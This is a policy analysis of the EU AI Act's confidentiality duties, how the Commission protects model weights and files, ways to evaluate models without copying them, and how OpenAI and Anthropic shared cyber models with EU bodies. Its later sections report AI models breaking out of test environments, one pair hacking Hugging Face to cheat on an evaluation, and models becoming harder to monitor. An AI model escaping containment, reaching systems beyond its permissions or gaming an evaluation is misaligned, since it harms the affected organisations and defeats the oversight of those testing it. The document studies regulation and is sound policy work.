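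The EU's code of practice is a useful comparison because the Commission endorsed it as a way for providers to comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets each signatory set its own security goal instead of imposing a RAND level. The goal must at least protect against insiders and against outsiders without state backing, which is close to RAND's level three. For models whose weights they have not released, signatories must meet a list of objectives or explain how other measures achieve the same result.

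| | What the code expects of signatories | What the AI Act and procedural regulation require of the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers to plan for | At least non-state outsiders and insiders | Not specified |
| Copies of the weights | A register of every device and location that holds them | Deletion once no longer needed |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit, with the keys in a secure chip | Not specified |
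| People with access | Background checks, and a review of access at least every six months | Professional secrecy; outside experts must also keep up security protocols |
| Testing the defences | Staged attacks, and outside reviews if in-house expertise falls short | Not specified |

The Commission has duties beyond those in the right-hand column. Regulation 2023/2841 requires all EU institutions to manage their cybersecurity risks, but it is general and sets no specific standard for storing model weights. The Commission also has strict rules for EU classified information, which require approved computer systems and, for the higher grades, security clearances. It could apply those rules to a dangerous model's weights by classifying them on the ground that their disclosure could harm the EU's interests. That would quickly impose a demanding standard, but a computer system approved for secret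 documents may lack the specialised chips needed to run a large model.

No equivalent of the code binds the Commission. A signatory has to keep track of every copy of its unreleased weights and prevent unauthorised copying to devices it doesn't manage. If the Commission demanded a copy, the signatory would have to do what its own safeguards are meant to prevent. The Commission could solve this by promising to meet the same objectives and letting the signatory check that it does.

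The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The Commission could sensibly use the same test when deciding how much protection a copy needs, because a stolen model endangers the public less as better ones become freely available. The provider may still lose commercially.

### The documents the AI Office already receives

The AI Office can hold information worth stealing even about models it hasn't evaluated. Under the code, signatories send it a report on each model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They may send the report through a secure channel that the Office specifies.

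Each report describes how the company protects the weights and how those measures meet its security goal. It also includes samples from tests of the model's dangerous abilities, and describes the limits of its safeguards and the techniques the company expects to use over the next six months. The security section would help someone trying to steal the weights, and the planned techniques would be useful to competitors.

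These reports currently seem to me a bigger risk than weights held by the Commission, because they arrive routinely from several competing companies. Neither trade association emphasized this risk in its comments on the procedural regulation, which concerned evaluations. The Office could reduce the risk by reading the security sections on the provider's systems and keeping only its own conclusions.

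### Staff and equipment

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed over 140 people. More than 40 were in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and more than 40 may well describe the same unit at different times.

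The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The Pour Demain report that Lawfare cites recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A small staff means fewer people can leak secrets. But it also makes the Office more dependent on outside experts, who use their own laptops and work for other employers, and leaves fewer people to run secure systems around the clock. The AI safety unit's cybersecurity skills help it test whether a model can hack. Defending a network is a different job, and the Commission's IT staff would probably do much of it.

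In May 2026, after OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, a journalist asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards in case that access became a security risk. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Regnier replied that the Commission would take the necessary precautions where needed, but he gave no specifics and couldn't yet say which departments would get access. The Commission could publish the security standard it intends to meet without describing its defences, which a spokesperson may be right not to discuss in public. BSA's members routinely publish security certifications for their own products.

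National authorities are harder to judge, partly because some countries had not designated any by June 2026. Article 70 requires these authorities to have adequate staff, money and infrastructure and to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity, and governments must report on those resources every two years. The source-code power starts to apply in December 2027, so the authorities have until then to prepare. A leak from one of them would usually harm a single company rather than the public, because they probably can't demand weights.

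### Evaluating a model without taking a copy

Most evaluations don't require the Commission to hold the weights, but each way of avoiding that leaves a different risk.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access | Provider's servers | Someone steals the evaluator's login; the provider reads the test questions |
| Testing on the provider's premises | Provider's servers | Evaluators remember or carry out secrets; the provider watches them work |
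| Secure environment that evaluators reach remotely | Provider's servers | Someone steals a login that gives much deeper access than an API |
| Hardware supplied by the provider | A locked-down machine at the evaluators' site | Someone steals or tampers with the machine |
| Copy handed to the Commission | Commission's servers | Any weakness in the Commission's security exposes the weights |

The European Commission's procedural regulation permits all five, with the choice made in each decision. For live information shared through an API, the Commission defines the method and duration and may invite the provider to propose alternatives.

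The regulation is less flexible about how files are sent. A provider that sends source code to defend itself against preliminary findings must normally send it digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature proves who sent the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't stop an interceptor from reading the file. The Commission may issue technical specifications for sending files, and it should use them to require encryption. Registered mail and hand delivery are allowed only when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, so a provider can't insist on delivering the code by hand.

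A secure environment on the provider's servers suits most deeper tests, including retraining the model or changing its internal calculations. The evaluators upload their tools, run them next to the weights and take away only the results that both sides have agreed to release. However, the provider could read the tests, and evaluators can't easily tell whether they are testing the model that is on sale.

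Confidential computing could help with both. It uses chips that decrypt data only inside a protected area, which even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Before the test starts, the chip produces a signed record of which software and weights it has loaded. The evaluators compare this with a fingerprint of the weights that the provider uses to serve customers, while the provider checks that the evaluators' program can't copy the weights out. The evaluators then send their questions in encrypted form. The code recommends this technology for protecting weights in use, "as appropriate". However, researchers have broken several such chips when they could physically tamper with them, and here the provider has the machine in its own building.

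Logs are the other difficulty, and the Commission's own experience in March supports BSA's idea of a jointly agreed logging protocol. Unusual traffic helped expose the theft, so an order to stop recording how much data leaves the servers would remove one of the best ways to detect a theft. Such an order may go only as far as necessary, which should protect traffic records, but the Commission may not read the rule that way.

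In some cases the Commission might still want its own copy, for example if it suspected a provider of rigging the test environment. It would then have to prevent the model from escaping as well as from being stolen. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Stan describes it as the first documented case of its kind. If OpenAI's environment failed, a new one at the Commission might too, so the Commission should first test any environment it builds on models that anyone can download.

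### What evidence would settle the question

An independent test of the AI Office's systems would be the best evidence of whether they are secure. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, concluded in 2022 that their readiness for cyberattacks did not match the threat. A new audit could cover the systems that hold AI Act files and include a staged attack, and the auditors could publish the security level reached without the details. If the AI Office matched the third RAND level, companies would have much less reason to fear letting it hold their code and weights. A result well below that would be a strong reason to keep all unreleased weights with the provider.

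The outcome of the October investigation also matters, especially whether the attackers got near any company's files and how soon the Commission told those companies. The number of evaluations that ended with a copy of the code or weights on a Commission server is important too. If that number stays at zero, the security of the Commission's document store will matter far more to providers than its ability to protect a model.

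## Do confidentiality duties make developers more willing to share?

Defenders of Article 78 argue that companies tell a regulator more when it has to keep the information secret. The AI Office can now compel answers, but it still depends on companies' candour, because the threat of a fine for an incomplete answer works only if officials are likely to notice what is missing.

The Act's timetable allows a rough test, because Article 78 took effect in August 2025 but the AI Office could not compel model providers to answer its questions until August 2026. During that year, providers were promised confidentiality and faced no threat of a fine.

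### Why a developer might hold back

| Reason to hold back | What a secrecy duty can do |
| --- | --- |
| Leaks to rivals | A lot, though it can't make an expert forget |
| Theft of the weights | Little, because theft depends on the security of the computers |
| Self-incrimination | Keeps the evidence from rivals and most private claimants, but not from the Commission |
| Limits set by a foreign government | Almost nothing |
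| Fear of setting a precedent | Very little |

Developers may withhold information to avoid incriminating themselves, a reason that the argument for secrecy tends to overlook. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its monitoring missed a misbehaving AI agent for three weeks. Confidentiality duties bar officials from passing this information to a rival or a newspaper, but officials can still use it to show that the developer assessed its risks badly.

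In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but may not force a company to admit an infringement. A provider could probably rely on the same principle under the AI Act, but it would still have to hand over its monitoring records.

A foreign government may not want European officials to see a model even if they keep it confidential. BSA also feared that other governments would copy the Commission's demands. A developer could insist that those governments first match Article 78's confidentiality protections, but a hostile government would be unlikely to care.

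### What companies agreed to in 2025

Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 78 protects all these companies equally, so it can't explain their different choices.

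Their public explanations were mixed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that he thought went far beyond the Act. Google's Kent Walker warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, but Google signed anyway. Signing also has a benefit unrelated to secrecy, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

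Signatories to the code make fairly generous promises to outside evaluators who test a model after its release. They agree not to train on an evaluator's tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct and publish their findings. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A company that cared about secrecy above everything else would have trouble accepting these terms. However, signatories set the criteria for admitting these evaluators. Before release, they can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

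Signing did not make the largest companies open with the AI Office. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (March 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 had applied for more than seven months by then. The larger providers were also hesitant about the public summary of training content, which a confidentiality duty can't make them more willing to publish.

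### Access to the cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that there were about 40 of them and that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only one outside the United States. The institute is not bound by Article 78 and cannot fine Anthropic.

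By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers in August.

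OpenAI was quicker to offer access. In May, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads its work with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI had its own reasons to be helpful. A month before the letter, the Commission had said that ChatGPT should come under the strict rules for large online search engines, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

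OpenAI also presented the offer as help for Europe's defenders. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes equipping EU and national cyber agencies with the company's most advanced cyber models. For outside testing, it names the American and British government institutes but not the AI Office. An agency that uses a model to look for security flaws in a power company's software will learn something about what the model can do, but it isn't checking whether OpenAI complies with the Act.

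Anthropic made its own offer to ENISA at the end of May, after a meeting in San Francisco. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the talks then turned to arrangements for "secure access" on the European side. That turn in the talks is the best evidence in this episode that safeguards affect sharing. Info.sk also reported that the two sides had yet to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, which, if correct, means the European side also had confidential information to protect.

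The US government then became an obstacle. Anthropic had already told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, according to a CNBC report relayed in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. CNBC's sources said the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments because it wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. European promises of confidentiality do not address that objection.

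On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had cut access to two models to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), the order shut out ENISA, but some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview access.

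The White House later eased the restrictions, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the Mythos deal did not include the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the British institute didn't get that version either. This makes it less likely that Mythos 5.1 was left out because Anthropic doubted EU confidentiality, though neither the Commission nor Anthropic has given a reason.

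ENISA negotiated its access with Anthropic and was not carrying out an evaluation under Article 92. In an evaluation, the Commission would set the scope, duration and technical means, and could fine Anthropic for refusing. In the negotiation, Anthropic could leave out a version of the model, and ENISA had to accept that or go without access. ENISA doesn't enforce the Act's rules on models, so Article 78's confidentiality duties probably don't cover its testing, though its founding law has its own confidentiality rule. Article 78 may therefore have had little to do with the best-documented case of a developer giving an EU body access to a powerful model.

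### What the AI Office has demanded

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about them on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which Boursorama mentioned in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

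More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, while about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone therefore appears to be the total for both groups. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, and Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also lists Google.

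In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. It enclosed guidance on how outside testing should work, so it was telling companies what it expected while asking what they did. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how complete the replies were.

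According to Mondaq, members of the copyright group had stayed out of the AI Office's informal dialogues, even though these were confidential and carried no threat of a fine.

A second round of questions concerned the summer's security incidents. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic revealed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to a faulty set-up at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which gave Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

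According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public. The AI Office's enforcement powers began two days later. The disclosures may have been partly voluntary, but the Act already required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and both companies were about to publish the news anyway.

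The Commission did not learn of every incident through the voluntary briefings. Virkkunen said in November that it had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what they can share.

The AI Office therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg reports that the Office approached the companies in October, but Virkkunen said on 9 November that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. The earlier date may refer to informal contact, or to 9 October, when she publicly named the two companies as recipients of the August requests. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, which fits one in August and one in November, and that the latest replies arrived on 24 November.

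The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A frank answer to that last question could show attackers and rivals where the monitoring fails, and could also support a finding that the company had released a model it couldn't properly supervise. Article 78 addresses the first risk but not the second, because the Commission itself would make that finding.

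The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson said on 4 December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any decision demanding model access under Article 92, or any demand for source code. Compelled sharing has therefore been tested only with written answers so far, and these expose much less than model access would.

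### Whether the Act reaches models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission has no power to investigate the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act before the model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. If the exclusion applies, a company that answers the Commission's questions about them does so voluntarily.

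A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Act's text gives this reading little support. The testing exclusion depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on what the model does. Article 2(8) does make an exception to the exclusion for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that description.

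The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents similarly, as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lexis+, a legal research service, notes that the Commission already interprets some of the Act's duties on model providers as applying during development. For example, the duty to notify the Commission of a powerful model can take effect before the model is finished.

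The answer may therefore depend on when, if ever, the company sold the model in the EU. If it was already selling the model there at the time of the test, the exclusion doesn't help. If it began selling the model there afterwards, the Commission can argue that the company's duties cover how it handled risks before the sale. If it never sold the model there, it has a good defence, at least for that model. The Commission could still ask whether the escape revealed poor practices that also affected models on sale.

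Under the same rule, a company that keeps its strongest model out of Europe can argue that the AI Office has no right to examine it. This could matter for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic supplied only to selected customers. Better safeguards wouldn't do much to discourage companies from withholding models this way, though losing European sales might.

### Which explanation fits the record

Developers may be reluctant to share because of weak confidentiality, weak leverage before August 2026, or the US government's control over access. Because more than one of these explanations could be true and the evidence comes largely from two companies over eight months, any conclusion must be tentative.

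OpenAI offered access in the same month that Anthropic was still holding back, although both companies were under the same rules, which suggests that weak confidentiality was not the main problem. The talks over secure access in June show that Anthropic, or the Commission, took protection seriously. It is unclear how much the talks delayed access, because the US order interrupted them within two weeks. The British institute's early access shows that a company will share a dangerous model without anything like Article 78 if it trusts the tester.

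Neither the British institute nor ENISA can fine a model provider under the AI Act. Developers may prefer to show their models to a body that can't punish them. If so, the AI Office will struggle to get voluntary access, however well it keeps secrets.

The AI Office's weak leverage explains more of developers' reluctance to share. Larger providers held back during the year when the AI Office couldn't compel them, and the most reluctant companies began receiving binding demands as soon as it could. Commission officials expected this. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen had said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect, but this may be a coincidence because Washington had also eased its restrictions by then.

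US government control might explain why ENISA went without Mythos 5.1 in September, especially if the British institute was excluded too. Leverage doesn't explain it, because the powers already existed by then. US control also explains the June cut-off, which Anthropic attributed to the US order. It explains much less about April and early May, when Anthropic was meeting the Commission and OpenAI was preparing an offer. The US government may have treated OpenAI's model differently, or OpenAI may have been more willing to provide access.

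The two governments could still come into conflict. If the AI Office ordered access to a model that a US order kept from foreigners, the provider would have to break one of the two orders. Testing on the provider's American servers might not help, since the June restrictions covered foreign access to the models as well as copies of the weights. The provider would argue that it had no choice, but no court has ruled on that defence under the Act. The Next Web notes that Donald Trump has already threatened "substantial" tariffs over EU fines on Google, so the Commission would also have to weigh the political consequences.

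For now, leverage seems to explain most of what companies tell the AI Office, and the US government seems to determine much of what happens to the strongest models. Confidentiality duties probably affect how much detail companies share, and on what terms, more than whether they share at all. Defenders of Article 78 can fairly reply that without it, companies might have fought every request. The record doesn't show whether they are right, because the AI Office has always had a duty of confidentiality when supervising these companies.

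Developers' candour will matter more as the cases become adversarial. In an open letter in November, think tanks and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves, as Uuk reported in the same newsletter. They want the EU to become able to check those claims, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. That would make concealment riskier, but it would also give companies more reason to have their lawyers write every answer.

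OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early and may now face a case about the incidents they reported. Other developers could conclude it is safer to report only what the law clearly requires. EU aviation law deals with this problem by generally barring member states from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of only through incident reports. The AI Act has no such rule. Adding one would address self-incrimination in a way that Article 78 can't, but it would need an exception for gross negligence. The two sides would probably argue about whether letting an agent reach the open internet falls within that exception.
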